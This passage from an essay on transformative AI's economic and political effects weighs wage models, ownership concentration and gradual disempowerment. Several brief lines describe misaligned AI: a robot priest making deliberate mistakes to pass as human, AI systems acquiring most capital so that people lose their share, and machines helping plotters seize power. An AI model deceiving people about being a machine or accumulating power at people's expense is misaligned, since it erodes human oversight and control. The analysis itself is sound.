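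On these numbers, the limit is a long way off. At the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If that computer capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains in thirteen years on the lowest estimate and twenty-three on the highest. But replacing a worker may take far less computing than imitating her brain. A chip adds two numbers in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. The crossover could therefore come much earlier in some occupations than in others.

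Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without such machines. He imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they did before. Competitive markets already place workers where they add the most, so these workers must be earning at least that much outside the zone.

This result concerns total wages, so particular workers can still lose badly. It also fails if the zone needs land that the machines' owners would pay more for. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But that rise could go entirely to landowners, leaving tenants with none of it.

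The transition to this state may be hard on workers. If limited computing power holds back automation, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, pay can drop suddenly when someone automates the last task that used a particular skill. Total wages can then also fall for a while.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects feel easy to people but require enormous amounts of computing. If essential physical tasks require enough computing, people keep doing them for a long time and the labour share stays above zero. The share stays above zero permanently only if no amount of computing can do the tasks, or if the supply of computing stops growing. In this version, the roofer keeps her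 wage because P1 is false for roofing.

### How fast machines take over

Restrepo's limit leaves open how wages would change on the way there. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they need, starting with the least. Output in their model requires all the tasks together, so a glut of one is worth little without the others. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into the tasks that remain. But it also raises wages by making the output of automated tasks more abundant, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, provided that people save and invest enough to build the machines.

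Korinek and Suh simulated four cases, all starting with workers receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
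| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If the supply of harder tasks is endless, wages depend on how fast machines take tasks over. Under the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration, their formulas imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow more slowly if automation is faster than that, and they collapse if it exceeds 18%. If the supply of tasks runs out, wages collapse however much people save.

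In this model, "collapse" means that wages fall to what a unit of capital earns, which is also what a worker would produce with no machines at all. Restrepo can therefore say that total wages won't fall below their old level while Korinek and Suh predict a collapse. His old level is that of an economy without computing, whereas they measure the fall from the higher wages that partial automation made possible. If a plumber's pay fell from today's level to what plumbers could earn without any machinery, that would be consistent with both claims.

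Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also automate research, technology can improve so quickly that wages soar even after the collapse. But if 10% of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after twenty-five. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to operate but did not model them together. This is probably the largest gap in the economics of P2, because whether the repairer can pay her rent depends on which effect is stronger.

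### Partial automation, full automation and two economies

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, approaches the same question through shares of income. It treats production as physical equipment, including chips and robots, acting on instructions from people or AI.

Under partial automation, some essential tasks still need people. Workers move into those tasks, where they become scarce and well paid. Inequality may rise for a long time, but workers' share of income eventually recovers while the share going to AI software falls to zero.

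Under full automation, the shares of income going to workers and to software both shrink to nothing. Software loses its share because it can be copied onto whatever hardware exists. Chips and robots become the scarce resource, so their owners receive nearly all the income. Who those owners are matters a great deal, and P3 covers that question.

In the dual economy, AI systems control their own earnings, accumulate equipment alongside people, and respect people's property. People keep producing and earning in their own economy, which shrinks to a vanishing share of the whole. According to the paper, inequality among people is the same whether the gains go to autonomous AI or to foreigners. It may rise at first and then fall back.

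In a dual economy, people displaced by machines could fall back on trading with each other, much as they would without the machines. A bookkeeper could do a gardener's accounts in return for vegetables. The gardener would be tempted to use software instead, because it would do the accounts for almost nothing, but she can't buy even cheap software without an income. The main obstacle is land, which she needs to grow the vegetables. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and people who own none of these have nowhere to set up their own economy.

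A shrinking share of income also need not make workers poor. Workers who receive 1% of an economy sixty times as large are paid as much in total as workers who receive 60% of today's. So the models in which the labour share falls to zero don't establish P2 by themselves, because P2 also requires wages to fall below the cost of living.

### Workers and horses

The best-known argument that people could become unable to earn a living compares them to horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of farm horses did until tractors had replaced them all. He also knew that statistics could be misleading about such a decline, because high productivity per worker does not prove that the workers are needed. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*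 (1979) points out that harvests per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses. Likewise, calls per telephone operator would become infinite when the last operator lost her job.

Demand for horses collapsed in the twentieth century, after centuries in which warnings that technology would replace them had proved wrong. A horse could pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, yet canals didn't reduce the overall demand for horses. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine to one in about three years, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* reports that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million by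 1960.

Horses had a comparative advantage throughout their decline. In the forum post's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. A farmer keeps the horse only if that extra hauling earns more than the horse costs to keep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which probably slowed the decline but didn't stop it, perhaps because stables and vets didn't get cheaper too.

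Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016) quotes Leontief's 1982 warning that labour would lose its place as the main factor of production. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that since. Median real wages haven't fallen as he feared. But horses were also in high demand until 1900, so this mostly shows that no general substitute for people has arrived yet.

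The most important reply from economists came from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argued in *The race between machines and humans* that people can take up new and more complex tasks, in which they have a comparative advantage over machines. Automation encourages such tasks because it lowers the cost of labour, which makes further automation less profitable. But as they stated in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), this balance fails if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, and the economy then ends up automating everything.

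Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks are as new as they look. Writing instructions for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and trying again. If machines can already do each of those, they can do the new job as soon as it exists. People, unlike horses, can retrain as accountants, but they lose that advantage if machines can do accountancy too.

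Leontief pointed out that people aren't horses, because "they can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital and revolt. These are good reasons to doubt that people would share the horses' fate, but they concern P4. A pensioner with shares and a vote, for example, may live very well even if nobody wants to hire her.

### Work that stays with people

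Two kinds of job could still make P2 false. The first is essential work that machines can't do. Growiec and colleagues note that when most of a process becomes cheap, pay rises in the few steps that still need people. For example, if robots built every part of a house except the roof, roofers would become rich.

This works only while such steps exist, so it ends with full automation. Even before then, it may help few people. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. As machines improve, a shrinking group earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what capital earns. If only roofers and heart surgeons were needed, for example, society would still have to find a living for people who could do neither job.

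The other kind is work that buyers want a person to do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that a "relational sector" might stay scarce. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the desire for human company the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy, and give plays, sport, bars, coaching and therapy as examples.

Some of their examples are safer from automation than others. People watch a marathon to see what human legs can do, so a race between motorbikes would not hold the same interest. But people go to a therapist mainly to feel better, and Restrepo asks whether they would insist on a human if a machine knew them perfectly, never tired and gave better treatment. He asks the same about a sick child's doctor, and it is hard to imagine many parents insisting on a human. Demand for specifically human work is therefore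 probably much smaller than demand for the services that people now provide. It also depends on customers being able to tell humans from machines. Korinek and Suh mention that a robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

How large would the demand have to be? Take an economy of 100 adults who need work, with a total output of $15 million a year. Paying 80 of them $40,000 each would cost $3.2 million, so about 21% of all spending would have to go on human labour for its own sake. The general formula is

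s = f × w / y

where s is the share of spending, f is the fraction of adults who live from such work, w is their pay and y is output per adult. If output grew tenfold and living costs stayed the same, 2% of spending would be enough. Keeping workers' incomes in step with the economy is much harder. To hold on to the 66% of income with which Korinek and Suh begin, workers would need buyers to spend 66% of everything on them, however rich the economy became.

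Even 2% has to come from somebody. Suppose that one further person owns all the machines. Her workers will also hire one another, and if they spend half their pay that way, each dollar she spends on human services becomes two dollars of wages. She then has to buy the full-time services of 40 people. She can easily afford them, but it is hard to see how she would find enough for them all to do. If 50 people shared the machines instead, each would need to buy less than one full-time person's work, which sounds like ordinary spending on haircuts, lessons and restaurant meals. A human service economy is therefore much more plausible when many people own the machines, although people also need the wages least in that case.

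Performance is a poor source of mass employment, because one singer can entertain millions. Work such as companionship would employ more people, because each hour a client receives takes an hour of a worker's time. But nearly anyone could do it, so pay would be low if most displaced workers tried it at once. The jobs still left for horses are those that need a horse, such as racing and pony rides, and there are far fewer of them than horses used to have.

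A government could also create demand by reserving jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic" jobs. When they slowed automation in the baseline AGI scenario to the pace that was best for wages, wages grew exponentially instead of collapsing. The restriction started to hold automation back in year 14. It reduced output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy was giving up almost all the output it could have had. A government would face growing pressure to lift the restriction, and workers would depend on a decision that others could reverse, as in Michael's public jobs.

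### What has happened to employment so far

In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI, from late 2022 to July 2025. After controlling for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. The effect on employment was much larger than the effect on pay.

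The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported almost the opposite from Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had spread widely, but they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

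The two results can both be right. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, while the American losses fell on people looking for their first job. Michael warned in 1962 of this kind of hidden damage. But payroll records can't show why a graduate wasn't hired. Higher interest rates and over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic could instead explain the losses, though Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found the pattern when they left out technology firms.

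Evidence on the economy as a whole is also mixed. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. They also say that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Adoption takes time, and productivity often dips while firms reorganise around a new technology.

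Projections can't settle whether people could still earn a living if machines did every task better. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, American output is 32% higher by 2030, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. These figures come from a model built by a company that sells AI, and they describe only partial automation.

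Like the record of the 1960s, this evidence can't decide P2, because P1 is still false, so a displaced programmer can still become a nurse or an electrician. Both 2025 studies also describe workplaces from before the agents of 2026.

More data of the same kind may not help much either. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow at first whether people keep their place in the economy for ever or lose it within twenty years. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages collapse and then recover. A few years of rising or falling wages are therefore consistent with either outcome. It would help more to know how the cost of a machine's work compares with a person's in jobs that are hard to automate, such as repairs and nursing, and whether people who lose their jobs to machines find others that pay as well.

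## Who would direct the machines: specialists, owners or many people

Someone who loses her job to a machine may still have a say in what machines do, for example as a shareholder or a voter. According to P3, most people would have no such say. This could be true because only a few people know how to direct the machines, because only a few own them, or because someone gives a few people access and keeps everyone else out. The reason matters because training more people to direct the machines wouldn't make them owners or give them access.

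### Turing's masters and servants

In his 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing spoke of the machine's masters and servants. He expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", a word that still meant people who did calculations for a living. According to the text in *The Essential Turing*, edited by Jack Copeland (2004), the masters would write the machine's instruction tables, now called programs. The servants would feed it punched cards, repair it and collect the data it needed, acting as its limbs.

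Turing expected the machine to replace both the masters and the servants. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would take over the servants' work. For example, a device could follow a curve on paper, which would save "girls" from reading off the values and punching them on cards. The masters would lose their work because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write it down as an instruction table for the machine to follow. Once a mathematician finds a reliable way to solve one kind of equation, for instance, the machine can solve other equations of that kind without the mathematician.

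He also thought the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would surround their work with mystery and meet any dangerous suggestion, presumably that the machine could do their jobs, with "well chosen gibberish". Turing called such a reaction "a very real danger", so he seems to have worried more that experts would keep their positions by obstruction than that they would lose them.

If he was right, a small group of specialists can keep its numbers small by hiding how much of its work is routine. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because genuine expertise also sounds like gibberish to people who lack it. The best check is a rival who lets the machine try the work. Specialists would therefore find it hard to keep obstructing machines in a competitive industry, but easier in a profession that licenses its own members.

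In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run an almost fully automated America, and most of them still have jobs. In the town of Ilium, New York, they live on one side of the river. Nearly everyone else lives on the other side in mass-produced houses and has little to do. Vonnegut had worked for General Electric, where in 1949 he saw a computer-operated machine cut rotors for jet engines, a job that was very expensive when machinists did it.

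The machines in the novel repeat the recorded movements of Rudy Hertz, a machinist who is no longer needed. This is Turing's instruction table applied to manual work. The engineers aren't safe either, and a growing number of people from their side have already lost their positions and moved across the river. Skill doesn't fully explain who is on top. The hero, Paul Proteus, has inherited his father's reputation, and his wife would live among the displaced if she hadn't married him. After rioters wreck the factories, the townspeople soon start to rebuild the machines on their own initiative, evidently with some skill that they had all along but nobody had wanted.

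### Whether specialists would last

Skill gives people control of the machines only while it is rare and the machines can't run without it. AI laboratories are the best place to look for signs of change, because their researchers are most like Turing's masters and are automating their own work.

OpenAI reports its own figures for the research that its agents finish unaided, and those figures count tasks, which is a poor way to measure control. Suppose a research group completes 200 tasks a month and machines do 190 of them. People still direct the group if their ten tasks include choosing what to study and deciding whether to believe the results. If machines did those ten tasks and people did the other 190, the machines would largely direct the group. A claim that AI "leads" some fraction of a laboratory's research therefore means little without a definition of leading, and it would be more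 convincing if an outsider did the counting, because a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to report a high number.

So far, machines seem weak at exactly those ten tasks, judging by the evaluations they designed for METR. Automation may well make specialists more powerful before it makes them unnecessary. If every team permanently gave up 40% of its staff to keep its agents, a trade that OpenAI's median researcher would accept, three researchers would direct the work that five direct now. P3 would become truer for a while, because fewer people would each direct more work.

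The specialists' rarest skill used to be giving the machine instructions it could follow. Turing warned that it would interpret its orders "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so anyone who failed to say exactly what she meant would get into trouble. Specialists therefore had to learn an exact language. Today's systems take orders in plain English. A florist can ask for a program that warns her when she is running low on roses, without the childhood training that Michael imagined for his specialists. She still has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is bad, but a good florist knows more about managing her stock of flowers than most programmers do.

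Skilled people also rarely direct machines on their own authority. An engineer at an AI company does so because the company employs her to, and it can dismiss her. She can make demands while she is hard to replace, but the automation of research is steadily making her easier to replace. Specialists' control therefore looks temporary, unless they remain the only people who can tell when a machine's work is wrong.

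### The argument that ownership will concentrate

An owner doesn't need rare skills, because he can hire skilled people or, under full automation, buy skilled machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would put nearly everything in the hands of a few owners. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations unless redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt this. Although they think Piketty was wrong about the past, they think he is probably right about the future.

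They define full automation as a state in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Capital is everything productive apart from labour, such as scissors, factories and robots. They allow that people might still work and even earn high wages, so their argument depends on something like P1 but not on P2.

Trammell and Patel start from the premise that the accumulation of capital has so far corrected itself. When people have only two hands, a third hammer adds less than the first two, so extra hammers lower the return on each hammer and raise workers' pay. They compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If every owner keeps digging, water becomes so plentiful that all the oases together earn less than before. As evidence, they note that capital owners' share of income in rich countries has historically stayed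 between 20% and 40%. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports the view that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

Full automation would end this correction, because robots would supply the labour. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

The next premise is that few people own much. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. Trammell and Patel give the share of stock that each group of households owned in 2023, which lets us calculate the average holdings.

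| Households by wealth | Share of public stocks | Average holding, where the national average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

An average household in the richest 1% therefore owns 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half.

Many poorer families own homes, but a cheap house contributes nothing to an economy of robots. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a typical home's value therefore comes from the ageing building and its location near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less.

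They also expect the gap to widen after the transition, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Small differences in returns add up. Suppose one family has $10 million growing at 8% a year, another has $100,000 growing at 6%, and neither spends any of it. Over fifty years, the richer family's wealth goes from 100 times the other's to about 255 times.

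Their last premise is that hardly anyone could catch up. Today, a founder with a good idea can overtake an heir, and a poor country can grow quickly by importing machines for its workers to use. Neither could happen if machines founded the companies and did the work. A family that squandered its fortune would probably never recover, while a cautious one could put its fortune in trusts that stop the heirs from spending it. Nearly everything would eventually belong to whichever of the people richest at the transition, or their heirs, saved the most.

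### What the critics dispute

In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that owners' share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. One way for it to get there is for capital to grow without limit. People keep adding capital only while the return covers what the equipment loses in value each year plus the reward they want for waiting. Unlimited growth therefore requires

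r(K) > δ + ρ for every K

Here K is the amount of capital, r(K) is the yearly return on one more unit of it, δ is the yearly loss in value and ρ is the reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%.

His best point is that rapid progress raises the depreciation rate, δ, by making last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a finding that graphics chips, which do most AI computing, depreciate at 30% a year, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital. If ρ is 4%, equipment that loses 7% of its value a year has to return 11%, and chips have to return 34%. If returns fall below these required levels, perhaps because land runs short, capital stops growing, and the owners' share might settle at 60% or 70%. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so even chips would be worth adding for a long time.

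Albrecht thinks the owners' share could also reach 100% if machines were perfect substitutes for people, because labour would then be worthless. This seems too strong, because in Restrepo's model people still earn up to the cost of the computing that would replace them, even though machines can replace any kind of human work.

For P3, whether capital earns 70% or 100% of national income matters less than it seems. Suppose the richest 1% receive 54% of all capital income, in line with their share of stocks. They would then receive 19% of national income if capital earned 35% of it, and 38% if capital earned 70%. Both results are too high, because other wealth is less concentrated than stocks, but the share of the richest still doubles.

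Another reply, *Dos Capital* by Zvi Mowshowitz, complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, some of them false or even absurd. An important assumption here is that today's owners would keep what they own. A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay objects that rapid change creates new forms of capital, and that AI systems would know better than people which to acquire. The human share of capital could then fall to roughly zero. The rich would lose their position along with everyone else, leading to P5 without the few masters of P3.

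Trammell and Patel admit that it is also uncertain whether the gap will widen. AI might make private firms easier to value, or make it easier to pool small savings, and small investors might then earn nearly the same returns as large ones. Their case is strongest where it relies on what is already true, such as the fact that a few people own most of the stock. *Uneven Growth* makes a milder case that doesn't require full automation. In its model, automation raises the returns to wealth, so inequality grows and wages at the bottom are more likely to stagnate.

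### From owning machines to directing them

Receiving the profits from machines is different from deciding what they do. A retired teacher whose pension fund tracks the whole stock market owns a small share of every listed AI company but directs none of them. A founder who has sold most of his shares may still direct his company if his remaining shares carry extra votes. If a state owned all the machines and divided the proceeds equally, nobody would be rich, but a few officials might give all the orders, which would make P3 true. Trammell and Patel mention this arrangement as the efficient choice for anyone who cares only about income. They think a society would have to spread the capital itself to spread power as well.

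The number of organisations that control the machines therefore matters as much as the number of people who own shares in them. Marcin Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how the leading companies stay ahead. Their computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. Some of these companies also sell cloud services and office software. A hospital choosing among four models may find that all four run on one company's cloud or chips. Switching suppliers will also be expensive once the hospital has adapted its records, security and staff training to one of them.

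Computing power is more concentrated than the number of brands suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large AI computing systems. Companies owned about 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The data cover only part of the world's systems, so these shares are approximate. Marciniak points out that, as a result of this concentration, university researchers often can't afford to reproduce or test the companies' claims about their best models.

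Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and can't appeal against them. He doesn't treat size as wrong in itself. Openness and a right of appeal could therefore protect people who depend on an AI company, much as the courts protect the retired postman.

Competition between suppliers also helps, as it does for the firm that replaced its bookkeeper, but it does much less for people with no money to spend.

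### Privileged access

In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest functions for attacking or defending computer systems to a small group of testers. The testers have access because OpenAI allows it. They don't own the model, and plenty of other people presumably have the same skills.

There is good reason for such a restriction, because a tool that finds the weak points in a bank's software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Trammell and Patel mention the related worry that AI could let more and more people do increasing harm, for example by engineering biological weapons. But a restriction also lets the company decide who counts as a defender. Marciniak calls this kind of power private governance, because a firm's contracts and technical settings work much like public rules, although the people they affect can hardly negotiate them.

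Most access to the best machines already depends on permission. A company's own staff can use its newest models before customers can, and the company can withdraw that permission. Many people can use a machine this way while someone else controls whether it runs. Turing foresaw this kind of remote use in 1947. He told his audience that people who needed an electronic computer wouldn't each have to own one, because they could control a distant machine by telephone line, with equipment costing a few hundred pounds at most.

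Open-weight models are the main limit on owners' control. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it, and nobody can take the copy back. These models usually trail the best closed ones. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using a broader measure of ability, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

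How much a few months matter depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If ability doubles every twelve months, a model that lags by three months is behind by a factor of 1.2. If ability doubles every four months, the same lag puts it behind by a factor of 1.7, and a one-year lag by a factor of 8. Open models could therefore stay exactly three months behind and still lose ground in ability if progress sped up.

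How much privileged access matters also depends on what people use the machines for. It matters most in contests where the better machine wins, such as hacking, financial trading and war. A bank that has to defend itself against this month's best model may find last year's useless. In most other uses, people with a good enough free model don't have to depend on whoever controls the best one. The florist's program, for example, would warn her about the roses just as well if it ran on last year's free model.

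People who can download an open model still need computers to run it. Someone who runs one copy at home directs a single assistant, while a company with large data centres can run a million copies of the same model. The supply of new open models also depends on developers, who can stop publishing them whenever they like. If they stopped, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind the newest models every month.

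### Many people as supervisors

P3 would be false if a large part of the population shared in directing the machines. Turing described a similar arrangement in passing when he compared a program that calls on another program to a master giving orders to a servant. He said the analogy was poor because there were "many more masters than servants" and the masters had to share. Millions of people giving orders to the same few systems would share them in a similar way.

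In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that much human work will become the supervision of AI. People would tell the machines what to do, watch them and correct them. Factory workers went through a similar change when they stopped making things by hand and began to tend machines. Turing wryly made a similar forecast in a 1951 talk, saying that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

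Supervision employs many people only if each of them can't supervise very much. Let m be the economy's output as a multiple of today's, and let k be the number of today's workers whose output one supervisor can oversee. The fraction of today's workforce that finds work as supervisors is then

e = m / k

up to a maximum of 1. If each supervisor oversees what 50 workers produce now and output stays the same, 2% of the workforce has a job, which happens to be the figure that Time's radical prophets gave in 1965. If output grows tenfold, 20% has one. Employing everyone would take fifty times today's output.

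k is also unlikely to stay constant. An insurer might begin by having people read every decision a machine makes on a claim. If they seldom find a mistake, it will probably have them read one in ten, then one in a hundred. The more reliable machines become, the faster output has to grow to keep the supervisors employed. Mistakes that are rare but very serious help keep supervisors in demand, since an airline may want someone watching even if she intervenes only once in ten years.

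Supervision is also a task. If P1 is true, machines do it better and more cheaply, so this forecast implies that P1 is false for supervision. That could be right, since people may insist that a person answer for important decisions, and somebody has to tell the machines what people want. But a customer who decides what she wants does so for herself, and nobody pays her for it.

A government could require a human signature on every loan or prescription, but the signers' jobs would be as insecure as Michael's public jobs. People who lost their work to machines would also need to be able to do these jobs. If checking a machine's chemistry requires a chemist, supervision jobs would do little for a million lorry drivers.

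Even if supervision employed millions, P3 might still be true. A supervisor may be able to stop the machine she watches, but her employer tells her when to stop it and can replace her if she disobeys. She might be less like Turing's masters, who planned the instruction tables, than like the servants who fed in the cards. She would have a real share in directing the machine only if she could refuse an order and keep her job, which depends on her legal protection and on how hard she is to replace.

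## Political power and income for people whose work is not needed

According to P4, people whose work nobody needs would have no power over the few who direct the machines, and would live on whatever those few chose to give them. The main argument for this concerns *leverage*, the power people have because others need their work, taxes, obedience or military service. For example, a supervisor who can refuse an order and still keep her job has some power over her employer, but someone whose work nobody needs has no order to refuse.

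### Why being needed matters

Governments and firms have often treated ordinary people well because they needed something from them. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and teach them to read. A firm that can't find enough welders pays welders more. People can also threaten to withhold what they supply. If machines supplied the same things, governments and firms would lose that reason, people would lose that threat, and good treatment would have to come from goodwill, habit or law.

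| What people supply | How they can use it | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike or resign | Software and robots |
| Taxes | Evade them, or demand a say in return | Taxes on companies that own machines |
| Military and police service | Refuse orders or change sides | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Administration | Delay, leak or resign | Software that runs government offices |
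| Spending | Boycott a seller | Trade among the owners of machines |

In Emerson's terms, each row is a way powerful people depend on everyone else. The argument for P4 holds only if nearly all of these forms of dependence end, because one strong form of leverage can make up for the loss of the others. For example, an unemployed man who can still refuse to fight matters a great deal to a government at war.

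Military and police service matters most to anyone who wants to seize power by force. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Someone with an army of obedient machines would need fewer willing people. Fewer people would also know about the plan beforehand. If each of n people independently has a probability q of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

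(1 − q)^n

If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 200 people stays secret less than 2% of the time, while one that needs ten stays secret about 82% of the time. In practice, conspirators don't decide independently, since many wait to see what the others do. Developers could build military machines that refuse illegal orders, but this would help only if the plotters couldn't change the machines' instructions.

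Rich and senior people could lose leverage too. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) warns that the AI boom in China and America could create "a new class of kowtowing elites".

### How the economy and the state could fail together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

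Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and customers mostly have money because they do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the labour share, the part paid to people for their work, has been around 60% for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would have less to spend unless someone redistributed income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

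People could lose influence over the economy without anyone intending it. The competition that Michael expected to push firms into automating could also push them to let machines choose suppliers and investments. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for machines. People may also stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which increases the machines' advantage. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

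Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to depend less on its people, too. Governments would raise most of their revenue from the machines' profits, and would gain little from educating people or giving them a say. Today's police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that mistreats the population risks a mutiny. That risk would be much smaller if the government relied on surveillance software and autonomous weapons. The law could also become so complicated that people couldn't use it without a machine's help. Elections might continue even as politicians asked machines which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

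The state could try to rescue people from a failing economy by taxing the machines' owners and paying everyone an income. The paper's best point is that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. The government would rely less on taxes from its citizens' work, and it would gain economic leverage over them by paying their income.

A changing economy can also weaken the protection the state offers. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would keep people in work, and each success brings them more money for lobbying. The tobacco industry similarly used its wealth for decades to influence the law and public attitudes.

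The paper identifies these incentives but doesn't estimate how strong they are. A government that has leverage over its citizens may also still be one that they elected and can dismiss. The paper concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi welcomes the paper and doesn't know of a good solution either.

### Whether anyone would pay to support people

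Drago and Laine (2025) make a harsher version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They claim that powerful organisations care about ordinary people only because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, organisations have no financial reason to invest in people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. An earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, later included in the series, argues that the main worry is society having less incentive to care about people at all, rather than inequality between them.

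Jobs may not be safe even when customers want a person to do them. Drago and Laine point out that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody has to fund the school. A government that will never tax the pupils' earnings gets no financial return from teaching them.

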